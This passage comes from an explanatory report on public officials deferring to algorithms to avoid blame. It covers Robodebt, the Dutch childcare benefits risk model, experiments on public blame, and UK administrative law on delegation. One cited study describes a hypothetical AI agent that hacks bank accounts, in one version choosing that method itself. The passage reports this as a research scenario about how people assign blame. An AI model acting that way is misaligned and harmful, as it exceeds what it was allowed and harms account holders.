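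Robodebt fits the theory of defensive deference badly because the software did not recommend debts to officials who could refuse them. Polish clerks, by contrast, could change an unemployed person's profile if they doubted it. According to the Public Service Commission, some front-line and junior staff in Australia raised concerns, but their superiors did not listen. These staff had no power to act on their doubts themselves.

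Morrison's decision in 2015 comes closer, because he accepted advice he could have questioned, but nobody has shown that he doubted it. The Royal Commission raised the possibility that he knew the paper was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking, but the anti-corruption commission found that the evidence fell far short of proving this.

Some officials seem to have protected themselves differently, by avoiding knowledge of the problem. Gordon de Brouwer, the public service commissioner, criticised officials for writing phrases such as "we need to discuss" in emails so that they could later deny knowledge. He also rejected "but I wasn't told" as an excuse. Officials who use this tactic make sure that nobody gives them advice in writing, rather than following advice they doubt.

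A minister who approves an AI system may rely on the same kind of assurance that Morrison received. If officials certify that the system is lawful and accurate, and it turns out to be neither, their certification will probably be a better defence for the minister than any of the system's output.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme tried to make such assurances easier to check. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that. The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had adopted these changes. But in 2015 the Cabinet committee worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and paid little attention to the attachments. A minister today could still miss a warning in an attachment, but would then find it harder to blame officials for hiding it.

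## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A self-learning risk model selected some of these parents for checks but, unlike Robodebt, did not calculate debts. An official reviewed each application the model selected and could approve it, so officials at least had the opportunity to defer to the model.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

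The benefit dates from 2005 and helps working or studying parents pay for registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for the poorest families and about a third for the richest. The tax authority's benefits division pays the money in advance and settles the exact amount later.

The Dutch lower house's inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020), describes an "all-or-nothing" approach to recovering money. If parents had not paid their full share of the cost, or a signature was missing, the division reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

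Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and a mother on a low income receives a benefit of €9,600. She should pay the other €400 but pays only €300. If the division based her benefit on the €9,900 the provider received, she would be entitled to €9,504 and would have to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have to repay the full €9,600. A high earner who made the same mistake would have to repay about €3,300, because high earners received a smaller benefit.

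If officials blamed the debt on intent or gross negligence, the mother had to repay it in 24 equal instalments of €400 a month, whatever she earned. Officials applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample of these cases and found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of them by the standards of 2020.

The law did not clearly require this strict approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the division that it should assess each case individually and could reduce the benefit in proportion. He considered the strict approach arguable at best. The division chose it anyway and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it, and the division took the rulings as permission to continue. The court did not reverse its position until October 2019.

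Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, had early doubts. In late 2012 his officials advised against recovering every year's benefit from one large group of parents, because of the harsh effects and the risk of bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be more lenient still and ask only for the contributions the parents had missed. In December the Council of State upheld full recovery, his officials told him that the law now left no other option, and he gave way. He followed advice against his own inclination, but it came from officials and judges. Nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that he was protecting himself, and the risk of bad publicity was a reason to be lenient.

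### How the model chose applications

The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, traces the risk model's hurried introduction to a television programme that exposed benefit fraud involving people from Bulgaria on 21 April 2013. Four days later, senior officials decided to speed up work on the model, which they were developing with the consultancy Deloitte. Staff finished it, tested it and put it into use over the coronation weekend, from 27 to 30 April. They chose the risk indicators from their experience of earlier checks, without testing them statistically, and nobody carried out a data protection assessment.

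In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explained how the model worked. Training on examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The model scored a month's applications at a time, and the 100 with the highest scores went to staff for manual review. The division said that in principle it reviewed everything above 0.8.

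The indicators included income, single parenthood, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. People who received their number long after birth have probably immigrated, so this was an indirect measure of migration background.

On a scorecard from May 2018, the citizenship indicator either added 8 points or subtracted 1. The division's director said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score but could never produce a high score by itself. Parents can receive the benefit without being Dutch, as long as they live in the country lawfully. The division dropped the indicator in October 2018, after a new round of training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory.

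Reviewers did not know why the model had selected a case. They could check what the parent had entered, phone the parent or ask for documents. The payment could be held up in the meantime.

A reviewer in that position could not tell whether a high score reflected an implausible claim or just a low income and a foreign passport. If she approved the application and the parent turned out to be a fraudster, she would have cleared a case the system had flagged, so asking for more documents was easier to defend. This is a plausible reason for defensive deference, but neither inquiry recorded what reviewers privately thought of the cases they handled.

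Reviewers also had reasons to be strict that had nothing to do with the model. The division received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn that amount back every year by reducing unjustified benefit payments. A memo from 2009, before the model existed, reported that staff could sense when something was wrong with a case but were not allowed to depart from their instructions.

### What the model added to the harm

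The model influenced who faced a check, and the recovery rules determined how much they owed for a mistake. If the division had picked applications at random, the mother in the example would still have owed €9,600 if hers was chosen. Under a proportionate rule, she would have faced a delay and a bill for €96 even if the model had selected her.

Selection was still very unequal. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). According to the benefits division, 82 per cent of the highest-risk group had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7 per cent of other applicants. About 21 per cent of this group lacked Dutch nationality, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the others. This is partly because the benefit pays poorer parents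 more. A separate rule flagged anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year in benefits.

Fraud teams did much of the harm without the model. From 2013 a team known as CAF investigated childcare organisations, and the division sometimes stopped the benefit of all the parents who used one. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong. In the CAF 11 case, the division kept pursuing parents after investigators had concluded that the childcare organisation had not committed fraud. Staff also ran their own searches by nationality. According to Amnesty International, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians.

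Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother and one of the best-known victims, seems to have been caught up in a group investigation. She received a letter demanding €125,000. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, quoted her testimony that her file contained conversations between staff and the fraud team, and showed how they had treated all the parents at her childcare provider.

The fraud teams used the model's scores as extra information about people already under suspicion. In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model, but it had to correct this in April 2022. The finance ministry's files did not include the model's results, so the second inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked, and nobody can say how many families suffered because of it.

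### Who took the blame

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 because of *Ongekend onrecht*, an inquiry report published a month earlier. The report focused on what ministers had known and said little about the algorithm, because the inquiry's terms of reference did not include risk profiles.

The inquiry found that Weekers, his successor Eric Wiebes, social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher and prime minister Mark Rutte had all helped launch the tough approach to fraud. Weekers and Wiebes testified that they had not known how the division treated parents. Rutte, who had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud, conceded that the committee's tough line might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

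The political consequences were uneven. Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes, had already resigned in December 2019. Wiebes, by then economics minister, left office immediately in January 2021. Asscher, who had become leader of the opposition Labour Party, gave up the leadership and did not stand in the March election. Rutte's party won that election. He stayed on as caretaker, formed a new cabinet in January 2022 and remained prime minister until 2024. The cabinet's joint resignation may have helped him, because it spread responsibility across all its members only two months before a scheduled election.

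In 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the benefits division's use of nationality data, including in the risk model. It fined the tax authority another €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The money went from one part of the state to another, so no official paid personally. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

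### Whether anyone used the model as an excuse

Hardly anyone seems to have tried to blame the algorithm. Ministers said they had not known, and the benefits division could cite the courts. When the data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, the junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, accepted them, as she recalled in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

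The government came closest to using the model to shift blame when it told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality. But the government was defending the model, and its argument did not prevent the fine.

Deloitte and the division disagreed about who was responsible for the missing data protection assessment. Deloitte had assumed it was the division's job, while the official who led the division's enforcement team said that such assessments did not exist at the time. A former Deloitte manager also gave the second inquiry a 2016 presentation containing a warning that the division was not retraining the model regularly and did not understand the risk scores. Such a written warning is probably a better defence for a contractor than the model's output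 is for the officials who used it.

The court rulings gave officials a much stronger defence against blame than a risk score could, since the country's highest administrative judges had approved the harshest part of the policy. The first inquiry accepted that the rulings helped explain why the injustice lasted so long, but still said they could never excuse it. It also blamed the judges, so officials shared the blame with them.

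### When approving a claim becomes the safe choice

After the scandal, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) reports that nearly all the individual assessments are complete, but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). It would need to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027.

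Some children of victims were taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of all these cases will not happen for now. In November 2026 a court in The Hague found the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

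The state has also compensated people it had not wronged. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the errors delayed help for real victims.

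Blame avoidance may be part of the explanation. Officials risked causing a second scandal if they turned away a real victim, while they risked little by approving a doubtful claim. But the government had also promised to pay quickly, which leads to errors even when officials don't fear blame.

### More caution about algorithms

A scandal can similarly make officials more afraid of trusting an algorithm. Suppose that after a scandal the care-home inspector expects blame of 5 instead of 1 for wrongly following the advice, while the blame for wrongly overriding it stays at 3. She now overrides the advice if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 37.5 per cent, down from 75 per cent. If she puts that chance at 45 per cent, she rejects the advice to protect herself, although she believes it is probably right. In 100 such cases she would send the team to the wrong home 55 times instead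 of 45.

There is little direct evidence that Dutch officials now behave this way. The civil servants who were wary of the algorithm in the school-board experiment faced no blame for their choices, so they may simply have learned from the scandal that algorithms can be unfair. Fear of blame would matter more in cases that a journalist or an inquiry might later examine.

Amnesty International called for a public register of government algorithms and binding human-rights assessments at every stage of their use. The government published a method for such assessments in 2021 and opened a national register in December 2022. Both make it easier for outsiders to find a bad system, which should make officials more careful about adopting one. But they could also give officials a new way to avoid blame, since an official who followed a faulty system could point out that it was in the register and had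 passed its assessment, much as the benefits division pointed to the courts.

NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024) reports that Amnesty thought the government had still not taken effective, binding measures. In May 2026, according to NL Times, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. Dutch agencies were evidently still using the practice more than five years after the cabinet fell, despite the fear of another scandal.

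## Experiments on whom the public blames

The algorithms in the English, Australian and Dutch scandals gave politicians little protection, but nobody knows how much blame those politicians would have faced if people had made the same mistakes without a computer. Survey experiments can partly address this. Researchers describe the same bad outcome to all participants, vary only the advice behind it, and compare how much participants blame the decision-maker.

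### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal crash

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) is the most direct test. Respondents read about a judge who must decide whether to imprison a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. The judge always grants probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one version, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm recommends probation and the judge agrees, or it recommends prison and the judge disagrees. Further versions replace the algorithm with an experienced probation officer, or include both.

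The legal scholar Harry Surden had used a very similar story to argue that judges are safer if they adopt a risk score than if they override it. So Ozer and colleagues predicted that the judge would get less blame for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and more for disagreeing with it.

The results, from about 2,800 Americans in two representative samples, did not show the expected protection. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents blamed the judge about 0.8 points more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 0.5 points more for overriding it. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

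These effects are small. The gap between 9 and 6 per cent could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences between the algorithm and the probation officer. The advice had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the three main versions with 1,423 new respondents, the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The safest reading is that the algorithm did little to raise or lower blame.

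In the care-home inspector's model, this puts the blame for following wrongly (F) close to the blame for overriding wrongly (O). Suppose a judge who decides alone gets a blame score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the larger, first set of results, F is then 0.59 and O is 0.56, which gives a threshold of about 49 per cent. An official who feared only this kind of public blame would have no reason to follow advice she thought was probably wrong.

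A real judge who receives a recommendation to imprison must also consider the blame for a needless prison sentence. The experiment could not measure that blame, because the mistake was always a release and, as with bail, nobody can prove that locking someone up was needless.

### When following looks like giving up the decision

Agreeing with an algorithm may fail to protect a judge from blame because it looks like giving up the job of judging. In the second study, Ozer and colleagues also asked respondents whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Respondents were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on her own judgment when she had agreed with the algorithm, and those who said so blamed her more. Some made the same point in written comments, such as "they hold the office".

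The researchers estimate that this explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame in that study might be zero, so the estimate is weak evidence. Causation could also run the other way, with respondents first blaming the judge and then deciding that she should have thought harder.

Trust in experts mattered more clearly when the judge overrode the algorithm. Respondents with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33 per cent more than those with the least. People who distrust experts seem to have thought she was right to ignore the advice, even though it turned out to be correct. An override attracted more blame than deciding alone only among the most trusting respondents, who were a minority.

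An average across the whole public may therefore understate the risk for an official whose critics trust experts more than most people do. Auditors and senior civil servants might be such critics, though the study did not sample them. A similar effect could help explain why mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct AI system.

### Blame for the authority behind the algorithm

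The public may treat an institution differently from a named judge. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by public bodies. Respondents held the bodies no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But they held a body less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the body had built its own.

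A ministry might therefore avoid some blame by buying a system instead of developing one. This would be because a contractor could share the blame, much as Gavin Williamson could point to Ofqual, and not because the system was automated.

Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, reported a different result from an experiment in China with 1,098 citizens. Participants blamed government authorities less for administrative errors if AI had made the decision or assisted with it. This is the best evidence from the public sector that AI can protect an authority from blame.

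The reason the two results differ is unclear. Dutch respondents had lived through the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them less willing to accept an algorithm as an excuse. People may also be more forgiving of an ordinary administrative error than of discrimination, or Chinese and Dutch citizens may expect different things of their governments. The Chinese study compared AI errors with human ones, so it does not establish that an official is safer following an AI system than overriding it.

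### Delegating a task to a machine

There is also laboratory evidence that algorithms provide cover from blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) gave 149 participants in Germany ten logic puzzles each. Participants then chose whether to submit their own answers or a substitute's. The substitute was another participant for some and, for the rest, an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as the participants did. The researchers picked one answer at random and paid a third person if it was correct. That person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on who had produced the answer and whether it was right.

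Third parties on average added to the participant's pay even when the answer was wrong, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. They added €1.30 if the algorithm had made the mistake and €0.85 if the participant had. When the substitute was a person instead of an algorithm, they added €0.83 if the substitute had made the mistake and €0.73 if the participant had. Only the difference in the algorithm case was statistically significant.

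Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But they tested each gap separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other. Their figures imply that chance alone would produce a difference this big between the gaps about one time in five.

Participants didn't exploit the protection, if it existed. They delegated to the algorithm 56 per cent of the time and to a person 46 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which benefited the third person.

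Delegating in this way also differs from taking advice, because participants who delegated gave up control before knowing which answer would count. The judge in the probation story saw a specific recommendation, could have refused it, and held an office that required her to decide. That may be why accepting the advice looked like a failure of duty, while handing over a puzzle did not. The laboratory task is closer to a minister's decision to automate a whole process, as with Robodebt, but a difference of 44 cents between strangers is weak evidence of what happens after a national scandal.

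### Advice to be selfish

Advice did protect people from punishment in an experiment about selfishness. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, asked participants to either keep 100 points, which were worth real money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some participants first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or the AI model GPT-4. Another 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the chooser.

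Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. The average fell to 4.34 if the chooser had followed selfish advice and rose to 6.12 if the chooser had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no difference to the punishment. Putting 6.12 and 4.34 into the inspector's formula gives a threshold of about 59 per cent, which would produce some defensive deference.

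The results may differ from those of the probation experiment partly because each person in this experiment saw every combination of advice and choice and could compare them, while Ozer and colleagues showed each respondent only one version. The kind of wrongdoing also differed. Someone who takes all the money on advice may look less greedy than someone who does it unprompted, but nobody suspected the judge of profiting from probation. The result may therefore apply better to an official who uses advice to excuse a self-serving choice than to one who makes an honest mistake.

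People who behaved generously after advice to be selfish were punished slightly more than people who behaved generously without advice. Leib and colleagues had expected almost no punishment of generous choices, whatever the advice. Some people may dislike it when others disregard advice. If so, an official who overrides a recommendation could be penalized even when the override turns out well.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

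An official who works with an AI system may get more blame than one who works with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story left it unclear which member was at fault.

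In all four studies, participants held a person more responsible when their teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. In the second study, a person whose team had caused serious harm was rated 66 for responsibility when paired with AI and 51 when paired with another person. Participants also held themselves more responsible when they imagined being paired with AI, although that meant accepting more responsibility for something they hadn't clearly done.

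Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. People assume that an AI system works within limits others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to their analysis in advance, but the consistent results are some reassurance. A larger problem is that the studies always compared the AI with a human partner. Someone who works with an AI system may be blamed more than someone who works with a colleague, but still less than someone who acts alone.

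If perceived autonomy matters, officials might avoid more blame by using systems that act on their own. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described to participants an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user had told it to do so, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Experiments on software that only makes recommendations may therefore be a poor guide to how people will judge officials who use AI agents. But a public official has a duty to supervise, which the user in this story did not obviously have.

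### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame they take protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a pipe that clogged that night, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human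 error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but Elish argues that the coverage singled them out and neglected the people who had designed and run the plant.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) extends the argument to public offices. Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring an official to check the output, who can also be blamed if something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man following a facial recognition search, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the city's police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work".

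UnitedHealth, a private insurer, has used a related defence. In 2023 the families of deceased patients sued the company, alleging that its nH Predict algorithm had led it to deny necessary care. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that the company denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. If so, a reviewer who followed the tool could hardly claim that the tool made the decision.

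These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't show how often it happens. But they suggest that protection from blame may depend on rank, because a minister can blame a caseworker for failing to catch the system's mistake, while the caseworker has no subordinate to blame.

### Expected and actual blame

Officials might defer to AI to avoid blame even if the public would not excuse them for following it. When Kentucky's judges released more defendants, for instance, they may have overestimated how much a recommendation would protect them. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist, quoted in The New Yorker, who thought he was unlikely to contradict an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be held liable.

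Such a belief can make an official worse off. The care-home inspector followed advice she thought was 65 per cent likely to be wrong, because she expected three times as much blame for a wrong override. If people blame both mistakes equally, deferring nearly doubles the blame she receives on average. She may never find out, because few mistakes become public and she cannot see how people would have reacted if she had overridden the advice.

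No known study measures how much blame officials expect for following an algorithm and for overriding it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc included civil servants in their school-board experiment but did not ask them about this. A simple way to fill the gap would be to give officials the probation story, ask them to predict the public's ratings, and compare their predictions with the actual ratings.

The nearest evidence comes from private companies. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023), asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking aids. Each manager received a deliberately poor forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system, and could adjust it. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10 per cent would have to justify it in writing to a board that doubted their competence. Some managers, however, were exempt if they left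 the adviser's forecast unchanged. The table shows the average size of the managers' adjustments.

| Adviser | Managers with no way to avoid justifying a miss | Managers who could avoid it by accepting the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers adjusted the expert's bad forecast less when doing so protected them, but they did not do the same with the AI system's forecast. A wish to avoid writing cannot explain the difference, because accepting either forecast would have spared them the task. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an AI system as a scapegoat. Managers who felt more at ease interacting with the AI system adjusted its forecast less, so managers might come to see systems that converse well as better protection from blame.

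The evidence is thin, because only 56 managers could avoid giving a justification and the difference between the two advisers narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also inferred managers' expectations from their behavior. They cite contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to software.

An official who expects to be protected from blame if she follows the AI may also be thinking of blame from someone other than the public. Suppose people outside the office blame an inspector by 1 unit for either mistake, but her supervisor, who chose the AI system, adds 2 units for a wrong override and none for a wrong acceptance. O is then 3 and F is 1, so she defers until she is 75 per cent sure that the advice is wrong, even though the public blames both mistakes equally. A survey of citizens would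 miss the supervisor's blame, which is the only part that affects her decision. Courts and newspapers could have the same effect if they treated an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness.

The survey results are more relevant to ministers, who depend more directly on public opinion. In the experiments by Miller and Reeves, executives who accepted blame did better because people saw them as better leaders. The experiments did not test blaming an algorithm, but a minister who answers criticism with "the model recommended it" risks looking both mistaken and weak as a leader.

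## Ministerial responsibility when the adviser is an AI

In Britain, a minister's attempt to blame a model also conflicts with the constitutional convention of ministerial responsibility, under which ministers answer to parliament for what they and their departments do, including work they never saw. MPs, not courts, enforce the convention by asking questions, holding inquiries and sometimes demanding a resignation.

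### Answering for a mistake and being to blame for it

The classic example of ministerial responsibility is Crichel Down, about 725 acres of Dorset farmland that the Air Ministry bought compulsorily before the Second World War to use as a bombing range. The land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, whose officials resisted a request from a former owner's family to buy land back and broke a promise to let other farmers bid for it. A public inquiry criticised the officials severely. The agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned in July 1954, telling the Commons that he took full responsibility for their mistakes.

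In the same debate, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister must defend officials who carried out the minister's orders or policy, and must accept responsibility for their minor mistakes and correct them. If officials behave badly without the minister's knowledge, the minister need not defend them but must still explain to parliament what happened. This account is narrower than the rule that ministers must resign when their officials go wrong, which people often cite Dugdale to prove. A minister may therefore have to answer for a decision without being culpable for it. Dugdale may have been both answerable and culpable, since later research in the files suggested that he had approved the main decisions himself.

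This distinction gives ministers a reason not to overrule AI recommendations. Suppose a department routinely closes the care homes that an AI system identifies as unsafe, and one closure is a mistake. The minister has to explain it to parliament but can describe it as the department's error. If the minister had personally overruled the system and kept a dangerous home open, the mistake would be the minister's own. A minister cannot avoid answering to parliament by blaming the AI, but may still expect less blame for letting the department follow the system than for overruling it. That advantage disappears if MPs think the minister should have known the system was unreliable.

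### Advisers advise and ministers decide

In October 1989, MPs asked Margaret Thatcher whether her economic adviser, Alan Walters, was undermining the chancellor, Nigel Lawson. She relied on the rule that advisers advise and ministers decide. Lawson resigned the same day, so the rule evidently described influence poorly, but it does settle who is formally responsible. Although an adviser can be at fault for giving bad advice, the minister is responsible for the decision to take it. Since this applies to any adviser, an AI has no share of that responsibility.

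Human advisers can still answer for their advice. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) divides accountability into three phases: providing information, explaining one's actions, and possibly facing consequences. A committee can question an official, and her department can discipline her. An AI system can produce information and perhaps an explanation, but nobody can discipline it. Scott Morrison could cite his officials' assurances about Robodebt, but a minister who followed an AI system's advice would have to point to the people who bought, tested or approved the system.

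The courts become involved when a statute gives a minister a power and somebody else in effect uses it. Suppose a statute allows the health minister to close unsafe care homes. The minister could use AI in three ways:

- **Briefing:** the system summarises the evidence and recommends closure, and the minister decides.
- **Standing rule:** the minister instructs officials to close every home that the system recommends closing.
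- **Automatic closure:** the system issues the closure orders itself, and nobody looks at them first.

### Carltona and the official who acts as the minister

Under the Carltona principle, an official may exercise a minister's power, and the decision counts as the minister's own. The principle comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a food company challenged an official's requisition of its factory during the Second World War. The company argued that the minister had never considered the matter, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally, and that they must answer to parliament for what officials do with ministerial authority. If a minister gave important work to someone too junior to do it competently, the minister would have to answer for that in parliament.

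A minister who reads an AI briefing and then decides does not need the Carltona principle. The principle allows a suitable official to read the briefing and decide on the minister's behalf. Under the standing rule, an official signs each closure, but it is doubtful whether she decides anything. Automatic closure involves no official, so it would be lawful under Carltona only if the principle covered machines.

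### Adams and decisions that belong to one person

The Carltona principle does not apply if parliament intended the minister to decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted of both attempts. Decades later, the Supreme Court was asked whether the junior minister could make the order on the secretary of state's behalf (Parpworth, 2020, *Held to account*). In *R v Adams* (2020) the court held that the secretary of state had to consider it himself. The detention had therefore been unlawful, and the court quashed the convictions.

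One reason was the seriousness of holding someone in custody, perhaps indefinitely. Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona?* that judges have disagreed about whether a decision's importance should affect who may take it. The wording of the law also mattered in Adams, because it dealt separately with making and signing an order.

If the care-home statute required the minister's personal decision, both the standing rule and automatic closure would be unlawful. In *Adams*, not even another minister could decide in the minister's place. The minister could still use a briefing. In *McQueen* (2024), discussed in AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making*, Australia's High Court accepted that a minister relying on a department's summary need not read every document. But if a summary omits something the minister was legally bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider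 it. An AI summary that left out a care home's reply to the allegations could make the closure unlawful in the same way.

### Lavender and the minister who always agreed

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to allow such digging only if the agriculture minister did not object, and the agriculture minister had objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the policy had in effect given the housing minister's decision to the agriculture minister.

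The judge found both unlawful delegation and fettering of discretion, two faults that often occur together. Unlawful delegation means handing a power to someone whom parliament did not choose. Fettering a discretion means following a rule so rigidly that one stops considering whether a particular case deserves an exception. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, suggest that officials risk fettering their discretion when they use an algorithm built in-house, and improperly delegating it when an outside company built the algorithm.

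The standing rule on care homes closely resembles the policy in Lavender, with an AI system in place of the agriculture minister. The rule would probably be unlawful unless the statute allowed it. A softer rule, under which officials normally follow the system but consider reasons for an exception, would be much safer legally. Automatic closure is worse than the standing rule in this respect, because nobody is available to hear reasons for an exception. Even the briefing could be unlawful if the minister approved each recommendation without thinking about it.

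### When routine deference breaks the law

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches the rules against delegation and fettering. In *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales described a possible lawful arrangement in which officials would have to show that they had exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and had considered all the relevant data.

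A high acceptance rate would not prove a breach, since officials may have considered each recommendation and agreed. Sales also points out that courts increasingly value consistency, so a department can defend following an AI system's recommendations in ordinary cases.

Officials may also have to find out whether the system works. In *Tameside* (1976), the education secretary ordered a council to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools, partly because he doubted that the council could select pupils without the teachers' help. The House of Lords ruled against him, and Lord Diplock thought the minister had not found out enough to judge whether the council was being unreasonable. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty to inquire should cover an AI system's suitability and reliability when its advice materially influences a decision. However,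 courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks courts can use it to require more inquiry when officials rely heavily on a system.

These rules change the care-home inspector's calculation if she expects a court to examine her decision. With O at 3 and F at 1, her threshold was 75 per cent. If following without thinking also carries an expected legal penalty of 0.5, whether or not the advice is right, overriding is safer when p is above (3 − 0.5) / 4, or 62.5 per cent.

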